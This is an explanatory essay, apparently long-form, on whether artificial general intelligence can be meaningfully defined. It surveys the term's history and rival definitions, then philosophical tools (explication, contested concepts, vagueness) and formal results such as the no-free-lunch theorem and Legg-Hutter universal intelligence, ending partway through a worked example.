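# Can artificial general intelligence be meaningfully defined?

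## What the term refers to and where it came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a kind of artificial intelligence, still hypothetical on most accounts, that could handle a very wide range of tasks. People contrast it with "narrow" AI, which does one job or a few closely related ones. Several technology companies say they aim to build AGI, and in September 2026 one of them, OpenAI, suggested that AGI may have arrived or be close, as Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Researchers have never agreed on a definition, and they also dispute whether a good one is possible.

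### Tasks, benchmarks and generalisation

Every definition of AGI uses the idea of a task, which is a situation a system can act in, together with a rule for scoring how well it did. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, writes this as a pair, τ = (E, U). E is the environment, meaning what the system observes and how its actions change what it observes. U takes the full record of what happened and returns a number. In chess, E is the board, the rules and an opponent, and U might return 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. Changing U to reward losing quickly would make it a different task, even though E stays the same.

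A task distribution is a list of tasks with a weight on each that sets how much the task counts towards an overall score. Changing only the weights can reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose the list holds only chess and translation. A chess program scores 1 on chess and 0 on translation, while a second system scores 0.4 and 0.9. The chess program wins by 0.90 to 0.45 if chess has 90% of the weight, but loses by 0.10 to 0.85 if translation does.

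A benchmark is a fixed, published set of tasks that gives different systems the same test, such as a few thousand exam questions with an answer key. Researchers usually want a benchmark to measure generalisation, which is success on cases or tasks that differ from those the system learned from, but often it can't. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, complained in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that a high mark on the bar exam does not distinguish a machine that repeats its training data from one with flexible ability. A machine that passes the exam may not be able to do much else that lawyers do, though a person with the same mark probably can.

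The standard example of a narrow system is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could not have played draughts. A language model's training is also narrow, since it consists of learning to predict the next word in a passage of text. But predicting well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, and once a model has those, people can put almost any request to it in words. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that this already made the first large language models general, though they were barely articulate. The range of tasks a system covers is separate from how well it does them, so on the same view a pocket calculator is narrow even though it is superhuman at arithmetic.

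It is less clear how wide the range must be. In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind sorted systems into two classes, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected that generality comes in degrees and proposed five levels. Policy documents have settled on a weaker term, "general-purpose AI", which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies to any model or system that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The 2025 edition warned readers not to confuse this with AGI and noted that several existing systems already qualified as general-purpose AI.

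### From Turing's game to company missions

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a question about a game. He argued that defining "think" by how people use the word would turn the original question into an opinion poll. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He thought this question was clear enough to investigate and called the original "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He was asking about computers one could imagine, since those of 1950 had no chance of succeeding. People still disagree about whether his question is the right substitute, as he acknowledged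 they would.

That paper bears on generality in two ways. Typed conversation lets the interrogator raise almost any subject, and Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, an addition sum and a chess problem. He also explained that digital computers are universal, meaning that one with enough memory and the right program can imitate any other machine that moves between a finite number of distinct states. This generality is in the hardware, since someone still has to supply a new program for each machine the computer is to imitate. People hope an AGI would make that work unnecessary.

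The statistician Irving John Good set a much higher standard in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than itself.

Neither man spoke of "general" intelligence as a special branch of AI, because the whole field then aimed to build machines with the capacities of the human mind, as Wang and Goertzel recall in their *Introduction* to a collection of papers on the theory of AGI. Early attempts such as the General Problem Solver fell short, as did Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project. Most researchers then turned to particular problems and mental functions. Many welcomed the change because it brought firmer theorems and better experiments,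 but a minority thought the field had lost its purpose.

The earliest known use of the phrase is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper on future arms races that Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland prepared for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. By "advanced artificial general intelligence" he meant systems that are at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could replace people in work ranging from running a mine to planning a battle. He added that they need not be conscious or resemble a brain.

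AI researchers arrived at the same term independently. In about 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel feared was too provocative. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel writes in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he did not love the phrase and that all three words bothered him. He objected to "general" because he thought no real system would ever be totally general. But the phrase recalled the *g* factor, the statistical measure of general ability in the psychology of testing, and nothing better came up. The book appeared in 2007, a conference series began in 2008, and a small research community formed around Goertzel, Legg, Pei Wang and others.

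Mitchell describes the term as an attempt to return to AI's original goal after projects like Deep Blue. Joanna Bryson, now at the Hertie School in Berlin, was already working in AI when the term was coined and remembers it as "a pejorative" that implied everyone else's research was trivial. Both accounts appear together in Scientific American, and both are probably right. Bryson points out that work on supposedly narrow goals such as game playing later helped advance machine intelligence.

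The term reached business partly through Legg, who, as IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* mentions, went on to co-found DeepMind. OpenAI also wrote AGI into its mission. Engineers, investors and legislators now all use the term. The psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks it is little more than "a very good marketing slogan".

### Strong AI, human-level AI and superintelligence

Writers often use three other terms as if they meant the same as AGI. They don't, at least not in their original senses.

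The philosopher John Searle introduced the term "strong AI" in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind and literally understands things. "Weak AI" is the more modest claim that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. Searle's distinction does not depend on how many kinds of task a program can do. His main example was a narrow program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories, such as whether a man who stormed out of a restaurant after being served a burnt hamburger had eaten it. Believers in strong AI held that the program understood the stories. Searle used the Chinese room thought experiment to argue that it did not. Conversely, a machine could do every job in Gubrud's paper without having a mind, and Gubrud would still have called it an AGI. "Strong AI" became confused with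 AGI because the inventor Ray Kurzweil used it for roughly what Goertzel calls AGI. Goertzel avoided the term, partly because of Searle's usage and partly because "weak AI" seemed an unfair name for programs such as chess computers.

"Human-level AI" refers to how well a system performs compared with people. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) distinguishes it from "human-like" AI. A human-like system thinks by processes comparable to ours, while a human-level one gets comparable results by any means. A system can be general without being either. Wang and Goertzel require only that a system can apply its intelligence to various environments, not that it always be correct or optimal, so a general system could be mediocre. Most popular definitions of AGI include a human standard, which is why "AGI" and "human-level AI" have become hard to tell apart.

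Superintelligence lies well above the human level, and Good's ultraintelligent machine is an early version of the idea. Many AGI pioneers expected AGI to lead to superintelligence because, as Goertzel told Musser, "the human level is an arbitrary point". Gubrud gave a practical reason why the interval might be short: a machine that merely matched human thought would also never tire, would have direct access to databases, and could be copied without twenty years of schooling. AGI and superintelligence are still separate concepts, although Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence or consciousness.

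### Two questions on which definitions differ

Here are five definitions, each cut down to a line:

- Gubrud's: systems "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence.
- Wang and Goertzel's: intelligence as a general-purpose capability, which includes generalising broadly to fundamentally new areas.
- OpenAI's: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".
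- That of the AI researcher François Chollet, which *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes in a long list of proposals: a system capable of "efficiently acquiring new skills" and solving novel problems that its makers neither designed nor trained it for.
- That of Dan Hendrycks and colleagues: an AI that matches the cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult.

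One disagreement is over whether the system must already be able to do the tasks or must be able to learn them. OpenAI's definition is based on what a system can do, while Chollet's is based on how it learns. A machine built with ten thousand professional skills but unable to learn another might satisfy OpenAI's wording but would fail Chollet's. A machine like a bright school-leaver, with no trade but able to learn any trade in a few weeks, would satisfy Chollet's but not OpenAI's. Some definitions include both criteria. Morris and colleagues, for example, measure performance, but they include learning new skills among the tasks a general system must perform.

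The other disagreement is over which tasks count. Gubrud was thinking of factories and battlefields, while OpenAI was thinking of paid work. Hendrycks and colleagues took their tasks from the psychology of human abilities, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the result as ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception. The tasks have also changed over time. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and have a fight. A later test, often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, required a machine to walk into a stranger's house and make coffee. Robots still struggled with doorknobs and laundry. Common definitions then dropped physical tasks, Mitchell told Scientific American, and AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person can do at a computer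 with an internet connection.

These differences go beyond wording. Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that the leading definitions measure different quantities, so more evidence about what a system can do will not by itself make their results agree.

### What "meaningfully defined" could demand

Someone who asks whether AGI can be meaningfully defined may want any of five things from a definition.

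1. **No contradiction.** "A computer that answers every question correctly" fails here. Turing had proved that any digital computer, even with unlimited memory, must answer some questions wrongly or not at all. Majumdar makes the same objection to defining AGI as the ability to solve any problem whatever.
2. **A definite answer in most cases.** Borderline cases are tolerable, as they are for "tall" or "adult". But "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks and under what conditions, as Aguilera Briones observes, and different choices can reverse the verdict.
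3. **Something that could exist.** A machine fitting the description must be possible in the physical world, with finite memory and time.
4. **A way to check.** There must be some test or measurement that would tell people whether a given system qualifies.
5. **Usefulness for a purpose.** The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called the replacement of a vague everyday concept with a more exact one "explication", and judged the new concept partly by the work it could do. For AGI that work might be guiding research, making forecasts or triggering a clause in a contract.

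A definition can meet some of these demands and fail others. Marcus Hutter's theory of universal artificial intelligence describes an ideal agent with full mathematical precision, and nobody can build that agent, though engineers can approximate it. A definite answer may also be one that no general method can find. Once someone has fixed the tasks, their weights, the scoring and the resources allowed, it is a definite matter whether a given system qualifies. Yet Majumdar argues, from classical theorems about undecidability, that no program could take the description of any system at all and always return the right verdict. (Testers could still draw a sample of tasks and estimate one system's score, which may be all that most purposes need.)

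"Scores 90% on this exam" is a consistent, definite, achievable and easily verified definition, but if Mitchell is right about exams, meeting it is little evidence of what the machine can do elsewhere. A vague definition can still be useful. Wang and Goertzel conceded that their own field had no consensus on what it was trying to build, but a shared attitude that AI is one problem, rather than several loosely related ones, was enough to keep the field together.

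## How something that does not yet exist can be defined

Many things that do not exist have clear definitions, including some that are impossible. A perpetual motion machine, for example, is a device that does work forever without taking in energy. This definition is clear enough for physicists to be sure that nobody will build one, because it would violate the law of conservation of energy.

Powered flight before 1903 is a closer parallel to AGI. Inventors wanted a heavier-than-air machine that could carry a person under its own power. That idea was clear enough for them to work towards for decades, though it left some borderline cases unsettled. In 1890 the French engineer Clément Ader got a steam-powered aircraft a few inches off the ground for about fifty metres, with no real control over it. Whether that counts as flight depends on whether flight has to be sustained and controlled. The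 Wright brothers' flights of December 1903 met both conditions, but some people still credit Alberto Santos-Dumont with the first flight, because his 1906 aircraft took off on its own wheels while the Wrights' ran along a rail. Disagreement about these early aircraft has not made it hard to recognise later ones, such as airliners, as flying machines.

### Stipulating, describing and discovering

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) distinguishes several kinds of definition, which serve different purposes. A stipulative definition gives a word a meaning that need not match earlier use. If someone announces that a "raimex" is a rational, imaginative, experiencing being, nobody can object that raimexes are really something else. A descriptive definition has to fit the way people already use the word, so a counterexample counts against it. A "real" definition states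 what a thing is, and finding one takes investigation. People could point to gold, and knew it as a heavy yellow metal, long before chemists worked out what it was made of.

A descriptive definition is usually expected, at minimum, to have no actual counterexamples. If no AGI exists yet, "a machine that runs for ever without fuel" meets that standard as a definition of AGI, because both terms apply to nothing. Definitions of hypothetical things can therefore be usefully tested only against imagined cases, such as a machine that has ten thousand skills but cannot learn another.

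A real definition normally starts from a sample, and on most accounts there is no sample of AGI yet. Humans are the obvious substitute. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have, which leaves psychologists to find out what those capabilities are. Hendrycks and colleagues used psychological research to list them. This approach assumes that human intelligence has one underlying nature to discover, as gold does, but it may instead be a category that people put together for their own convenience, like furniture.

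OpenAI openly stipulates its definition of AGI, introducing it in its charter with "by which we mean". Aguilera Briones argues that most other definitions of AGI are also stipulations, presented as descriptions. There is nothing wrong with stipulating. As Todd writes of an Anthropic model in *Do we already have AGI?*, "You can call Claude Opus 4.6 an AGI if you want". But the conclusions people drew from the older meaning do not carry over to a stipulated one. If a company picks an easy definition and then announces AGI, its claim is true under that definition, but most of its audience will take it to mean something else.

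### Carnap's criteria

Most of the careful proposals are explications in Carnap's sense, which keep the important uses of a word and make new decisions about the unclear ones. According to *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Carnap, his method starts by clarifying which uses need sharpening and for what purpose. The logician Alfred Tarski, for example, explicated "true" as it applies to sentences, not as it is used in "true friend". The next step is to find a replacement that is more exact than the old concept, similar to it, fruitful and simple. All four qualities are matters of degree, and simplicity only decides between candidates that do equally well on the other three.

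An explication has to be similar to the everyday concept, but it doesn't have to match it in every case. The everyday concept of a fish once included whales, and biologists excluded them because the narrower concept was more useful for biology. An explication of AGI can likewise depart from some ordinary judgements. It could exclude a very fluent chatbot, or include a machine that nobody finds impressive. But if it included Deep Blue, it would no longer distinguish AGI from narrow AI, which is what the term was coined to do.

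A definition of AGI is easy to make exact by choosing a test and a pass mark, but it can also be exact without a pass mark. Carnap noticed that scientific concepts often develop from a category ("warm") to a comparison ("warmer than") and then to a number (25 degrees). Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's five levels of generality are at the comparison stage, so someone can use them to say that one system is more general than another before deciding where AGI begins.

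AGI does worst on fruitfulness. A fruitful concept appears in useful generalisations, as "fish" does in biology. The policy researcher Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, finds that people mostly use "AGI" either to predict a sudden change in the world or to say that AI still has a long way to go. For the first use, she recommends naming the milestone that would cause the change. If AI could do all of AI research, progress might accelerate sharply. If it were as adaptable as people, people might lose their jobs permanently. If it could supply its own energy and chips, it would no longer depend on people. Each milestone supports a particular prediction, but the term "AGI" blurs the milestones together. AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* goes further, denying that a company's declaration of AGI would give anyone a reason to act.

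One vague word can also need two replacements. Carnap's example was "confirmation", as when scientists say that evidence E confirms a hypothesis H. E confirms H absolutely if P(H | E), the probability of H given E, is above some threshold, say 0.9. E confirms H incrementally if P(H | E) is greater than P(H), the probability of H before the evidence. A positive test that raises the probability of a rare disease from 0.001 to 0.05 confirms the disease incrementally but not absolutely. The philosopher Carl Hempel had shown that several plausible principles about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap argued that some of these principles were about absolute confirmation and others about incremental confirmation.

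Arguments about AGI can go wrong in the same way. Suppose someone says that today's chatbots are AGI because they can discuss almost any subject, and that AGI outperforms people at most paid work because OpenAI defines it that way. They then conclude that today's chatbots outperform people at most paid work. Each premise is reasonable in its own sense of "AGI", but the conclusion follows only if the word means the same thing in both.

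The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that explication changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. Carnap replied that many such problems come from imprecise language and rightly disappear when the language improves. This is true of some questions about AGI. "Is it *really* general?" may well disappear once someone has listed the tasks. But a person who asks about AGI because they are worried about their job has a real question, and Strawson's objection applies to an explication that replaces it with a score on puzzles.

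### Is AGI an essentially contested concept?

Carnap accepted that several explications of one concept could coexist. In practice, people dispute which of them deserves the name. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argued that for some concepts, such as art, democracy and social justice, this dispute never ends, even though all sides have respectable arguments.

He explained the idea with an invented sport, something like skittles, that has no points and no referees. One team bowls for speed and another for direction. The champions are whoever plays the game best, and every team's supporters believe that their own team does. They go on trying to convert one another. A concept of this kind has to meet seven conditions:

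1. It credits someone or something with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts.
3. People can rank those parts in different orders of importance without contradicting themselves.
4. The achievement can change with circumstances in ways that nobody can predict.
5. Each party knows that others dispute its use of the word and has some grasp of their criteria.
6. All parties trace their use back to an original example, or "exemplar", whose authority they accept.
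7. It is plausible that the competition between them helps to sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved.

AGI meets the first four conditions fairly well. Even people who dread it usually think of it as a formidable achievement. It has many parts, and OpenAI ranks paid work first while Chollet ranks learning first. The tasks used to define it have already changed from greasing cars to working at a computer. The fifth condition, that people who use the term know its meaning is disputed, holds for researchers who publish definitions, but Toner observes that many people treat the term as if it meant a single clear thing.

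The sixth condition is harder, and Aguilera Briones leaves it open. The human mind is the natural candidate for an exemplar, but it is not artificial, and some definitions do not refer to people at all. Gallie accepted a loose tradition of revolts and reforms as the exemplar for democracy, so the ambition of early AI, which Wang and Goertzel say their field revived, might be enough. The seventh condition is that rivalry over the definition does some good. It may have, since Chollet's insistence on learning gave researchers a reason to build tests that systems could not pass with memorised knowledge. However, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* suggests that such tests become one more leaderboard for companies to chase.

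Gallie added these last two conditions to separate contested concepts from merely confused ones. A critic of his sport could say that one team is trying to bowl fast, another is trying to bowl straight, and they are wrong to think they are playing the same game. This is a fair suspicion about AGI too. OpenAI's definition and Chollet's measure different things, so using a separate word for each would settle much of the argument. It would not settle which of the two a government or a funder should care about, and that part of the dispute does look endless in Gallie's sense. Aguilera Briones, who has compared the main definitions against common criteria, doubts that more evidence will settle the matter, and a partial fit with Gallie's conditions is enough to support that doubt.

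Gallie hoped that people who recognised a concept as contested would argue better, since they would see lasting critical value in how their opponents used it. He also considered that some might stop arguing and turn to force once they lost hope of converting everyone.

### Vagueness and the drive to the Bay Area

Even people who agree on what to measure may be unable to say how much of it is enough. This is an old puzzle about vague words. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding a single grain cannot turn something that isn't a heap into one. So two grains don't make a heap, nor do three, and repeating the step leads to the absurd conclusion that a million grains don't either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (*soros* is Greek for "heap") explains that the argument also works in reverse, so that removing one grain at a time from a heap leads to the conclusion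 that a single grain is a heap.

The same argument applies to AGI. A system that can do one task is not an AGI, and adding one more task never turns a system that is not an AGI into one that is. So a system that can do every task people can do is not an AGI.

This reasoning must be flawed, because it works equally well against "tall", "old" and "blue". Most philosophers of vagueness reject one of the steps. Some hold that there is a sharp boundary but we cannot know where it is. Others, called supervaluationists, consider every acceptable way of making the word precise. They count a sentence as true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and neither otherwise. On this view, "Deep Blue is an AGI" is false, and "a machine that can learn and do everything any person can is an AGI" is about as safely true as such a sentence can be. The systems in between are borderline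 cases. One can also accept the paradox and conclude that vague words are incoherent or apply to nothing. The encyclopedia calls this the most drastic response, and anyone who uses it to reject "AGI" must also reject "tall".

In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared AGI with driving from Los Angeles to the Bay Area, which has no boundary that everyone accepts. A driver going north on Highway 101 first reaches Gilroy, some eighty miles short of San Francisco. Gilroy is in one of the nine counties usually counted as the Bay Area, but many people in San Francisco would not think of it as part of the region. Still, the driver has plainly not arrived when passing Santa Barbara, and plainly has by the Golden Gate Bridge. The vague boundary is no reason to doubt that the Bay Area exists or that the driver is getting closer to it.

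Toner makes a similar point. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas, which people could usefully point to when AI was a long way off. She argues that the best systems now meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others', so the word no longer points in one direction.

Her argument also shows where the comparison with driving fails. All drivers on Highway 101 pass the same towns in the same order, so people who disagree about where the Bay Area starts can still agree about which of two cars is ahead. Heaps can be ordered too, by counting their grains. But one AI system may be far ahead of another in mathematics and behind it in running a household, and there may be no fact about which is nearer to AGI until someone decides how much each ability counts. The comparison also fails because the Bay Area already exists and people have been there. Finally, a vague boundary does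 a driver no harm, whereas some contracts and proposed rules depend on whether AGI has arrived.

### The case for dropping the word

There can be reasons other than vagueness to drop a term. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that AGI is not a purely technical concept, because intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, like "health". Anyone who defines it has to decide which behaviour is desirable, and they find such decisions throughout definitions of AGI. Leaving out physical tasks ranks mental work above manual work. Testing systems one at a time ignores what groups can do together. Defining intelligence as skill in reaching any goal leaves out the ability to judge whether a goal is worth pursuing, which favours machines that never question their instructions.

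They also doubt that anyone can avoid the problem by setting modest aims. Morris and colleagues said they wanted only a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. But the best scale for assessing risks may not be the best one for measuring progress, and choosing a scale for risks means deciding which risks matter most. Morris and colleagues also made a value judgement, though a sensible one, when they rejected purely economic definitions because people value other things.

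These arguments are persuasive, but they do not show that AGI is undefinable. Doctors measure health and economists measure poverty, although both measures depend on value judgements. Once those judgements are stated, whether something meets the definition is usually a matter of fact. People who disagree about whether making coffee should count towards AGI can still agree on whether a robot made it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would accept much of this, since they say they do not regard value-laden assumptions as a flaw. Their remaining objection is about who makes the judgements. Research they cite on the UN climate panel's reports found that being open about value judgements does little for people who lack the expertise to work out the alternatives. They want the people whom AI will affect to help choose the definitions, which would not make the definitions any less exact.

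The later paper, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, of which Blili-Hamelin was also a lead author, argues against AGI as a goal and describes six traps. Researchers think they agree because they share a word, run badly specified experiments, and present political choices as technical ones. They also adopt goals because of money or luck rather than merit, use the promise of generality to put off hard decisions, and shut out other disciplines and the public. The paper counts eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including the variety of tasks, the variety of data, success on unseen cases and the power to surprise people.

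The paper considers whether a better definition could get researchers out of the traps, and admits that it cannot rule this out. It responds that people want AGI as a goal largely because they want one unifying vision, while the field needs many specific aims, and that the word attracts hype however carefully anyone defines it. The first response is a good reason not to organise a whole field around AGI, but it isn't an objection to the concept itself. "Wealth", for example, is a usable word even though wealth is a poor single goal for a life. An explication also provides the more specific language that the paper recommends as a cure for vague goals.

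*The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) is entirely about the second answer, hype. Hanna and Bender call AGI "a vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance, and say that the definitions mostly suit whoever is trying to build it or raise money for it. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has said that he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition", while a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as $100 billion in profit. Hanna and Bender argue that the promise of AGI helps justify public spending and looser regulation, and draws attention away from social problems that need solving now.

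The word may have a meaning even if much of this is true of how people use it. When a drug company benefits from a broad definition of an illness, someone else should check the definition, but the illness may still be real. Hanna and Bender's own argument also requires the term to have some meaning. They say that AGI does not refer to any imminent technology, and that chatbots are proficient only at predicting words and fall short of what promoters promise. Judging that chatbots fall short requires some idea of what they fall short of. Toner also wants people to stop using the term, but she disagrees with Hanna and Bender about chatbots and thinks ChatGPT was already general in a meaningful way in 2022.

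It is also doubtful that a new term would stay free of vagueness and hype. Yann LeCun and co-authors have proposed a replacement concept, and Toner recommends "superintelligence" for AI far beyond today's, though she admits that this term is vague too. Hanna and Bender themselves observe that "AI" used to inspire the same awe, until marketing weakened its effect and "AGI" replaced it.

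## Whether a system can be general over all tasks

The most ambitious reading of "general" is success at every task. No machine can achieve that, because Turing proved that no computer program can solve every instance of certain problems. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose someone had a program H that always gave the correct answer. They could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then stops if H's output is "runs for ever" and runs for ever if H's output is "stops". H is wrong about D in both cases, so H cannot exist, and more memory or speed would not help.

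Other tasks are easy separately but conflict with each other. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe an environment in which one opening move leads to "heaven", where the reward is always 1, and the other to "hell", where it is always 0. Swapping the two moves gives a second environment, and a system that has to move before it gets any clue about which one it is in cannot do well in both. A sign identifying the environment would remove the conflict, so tasks only conflict if they look the same when the system has to choose.

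The same trick works for any policy, meaning a complete rule for what to do in every situation. If a rival policy ever behaves differently, there is a first point at which it does, and some environment gives a reward of 1 forever after the original policy's choice at that point and 0 forever after the rival's. Leike and Hutter conclude that for any policy, however foolish, no rival does at least as well in every computable environment (one that a computer program can simulate) and better in at least one. A definition of AGI as a system that no other system outperforms in this way would therefore include a machine that does nothing.

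What remains is doing well on average, and an average needs weights.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

All learning methods do equally well, on average, on cases they have not seen if every possible problem is given equal weight, which looks like the neutral choice. This is the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved for machine learning in the 1990s. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) traces the underlying worry to David Hume's doubts about reasoning from past to future.

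A small case shows why the theorem is true. Suppose there are three inputs, and an unknown rule labels each of them "yes" or "no". There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible rules:

| Rule | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | yes | no |
| C | yes | no | yes |
| D | yes | no | no |
| E | no | yes | yes |
| F | no | yes | no |
| G | no | no | yes |
| H | no | no | no |

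A learner sees that inputs 1 and 2 are both labeled "yes" and must guess the label of input 3. Only two rules fit what it has seen, rule A, which labels input 3 "yes", and rule B, which labels it "no". A learner that continues the pattern is right only under A, and one that guesses the opposite is right only under B. Each is right half the time on average, as is a learner that tosses a coin. Any other pair of labels for inputs 1 and 2 also leaves two rules that disagree about input 3, so every learner has an average accuracy of one half over all eight rules.

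The count works for problems of any size. With n inputs, k possible labels and m labels already seen, k^(n−m) rules fit the data. For any unseen input, each label is correct under exactly 1/k of these rules. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example with 19 inputs and 19 labels. A learner sees that input 4 has label 4, input 8 has label 8 and input 11 has label 11, and must predict the label of input 0. About 288 quintillion rules fit the three observations, and they divide equally among the 19 possible answers, even though most people would guess 0.

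Even the spread of results across all possible histories is the same for every prediction method. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, imagine someone who predicts on three successive mornings whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty. Any method makes no mistakes in one of the eight possible histories, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last.

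Wolpert's favourite illustration is cross-validation, in which researchers usually hold back some of their data and pick whichever method predicts it best. Picking the worst method instead would do just as well, averaged evenly over all possible problems. Majumdar uses the theorem to argue that "able to learn anything" cannot define AGI, since good learning always presupposes some structured range of tasks.

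All this depends on the strange premise that every rule has equal weight. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, observe that on this premise a thousand years of blue skies would leave a green sky tomorrow just as likely as a blue one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald endorse the criticism that equal weighting amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because no number of examples can change the odds for the next. Under that assumption, it isn't surprising that no method learns better than any other.

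Real data is far more structured than random data. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) show this in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* by compressing datasets. If every string of bits is equally likely, there is at most a one in a million chance that a string can be produced by a program at least 21 bits shorter than itself. Real datasets can be compressed by far more than 21 bits. The researchers also rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as advertisement clicks and airline delays, as if they were pictures, and gave them to neural networks designed for images. The networks still fitted the correct labels more readily than random ones. Language models assigned higher probability to simple number sequences than to complicated ones, even before training. If simple patterns are common in real problems and neural networks are biased towards them, one learner can do well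 in many fields.

Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, reach a similar conclusion about searching for the best option. If the problems in a set are equally likely, the theorem holds for that set only when shuffling the scores among the options always gives another problem in the set. Few sets have this property. For example, the set of problems that involve finding the highest point in a real landscape does not, because real landscapes have slopes and shuffling the heights would turn them into noise.

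Wolpert is not persuaded by the objection that some problems are more likely than others. He uses equal weighting as a mathematical tool and never claimed that all problems are equally likely. He argues that the unevenness has to favour the method someone wants to use, and that just as many uneven weightings favour its rivals. Ebtekar and colleagues add that experience cannot settle which problems to expect, because learning this from past problems is itself a learning problem to which the theorem applies. Evolution has the same difficulty. If a population began with equal numbers of creatures wired for every possible rule, the survivors of three tests would do no better than chance on the fourth.

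Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert has given no reason to weight the weightings equally either. They keep a weaker result that needs no weights. For any method that uses only data, there is some situation in which it does badly and another method does well. This limit on learners seems right to me, but it doesn't rule out a definition of AGI. An engineer can build a general machine without solving Hume's problem of whether anyone can justify expecting the future to resemble the past, as long as the tasks the machine will meet share some structure. The definition has to specify which tasks those are.

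### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg, who suggested the name "AGI", and Marcus Hutter made the best-known attempt to supply the missing weights. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

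The symbols mean the following:

- **π** is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- **μ** is an environment. After each action it returns an observation and a reward, so the scoring rule is built in and μ amounts to a whole task.
- **E** is the set of all computable environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1. It includes environments with an element of chance, such as coin-tossing games.
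- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
- **K(μ)** is the complexity of the environment: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, on some fixed computer called the reference machine.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, just as each extra toss halves the chance of producing a given program by flipping a coin for every bit.
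- **Υ(π)** is the agent's universal intelligence, its expected success over all these environments with the simpler ones weighted more.

Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many and any equal positive weights would add up to infinity. They chose to weight environments by simplicity because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already reward this preference. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58 next. Simplicity weights also remove the tie between methods in the no-free-lunch theorem. Lattimore and Hutter proved that, with these weights, some method does better than one half on average, though they call this result "extremely weak" because the advantage may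 be tiny.

This toy calculation uses two agents and only three environments from E. The first environment rewards pressing the same button every time, the second rewards alternating between two buttons, and the third is chess. Suppose their complexities are 2, 3 and 6 bits (real chess would need far more). The first agent is a simple learner that detects which actions earn rewards. The second is a chess program that presses buttons more or less at random.

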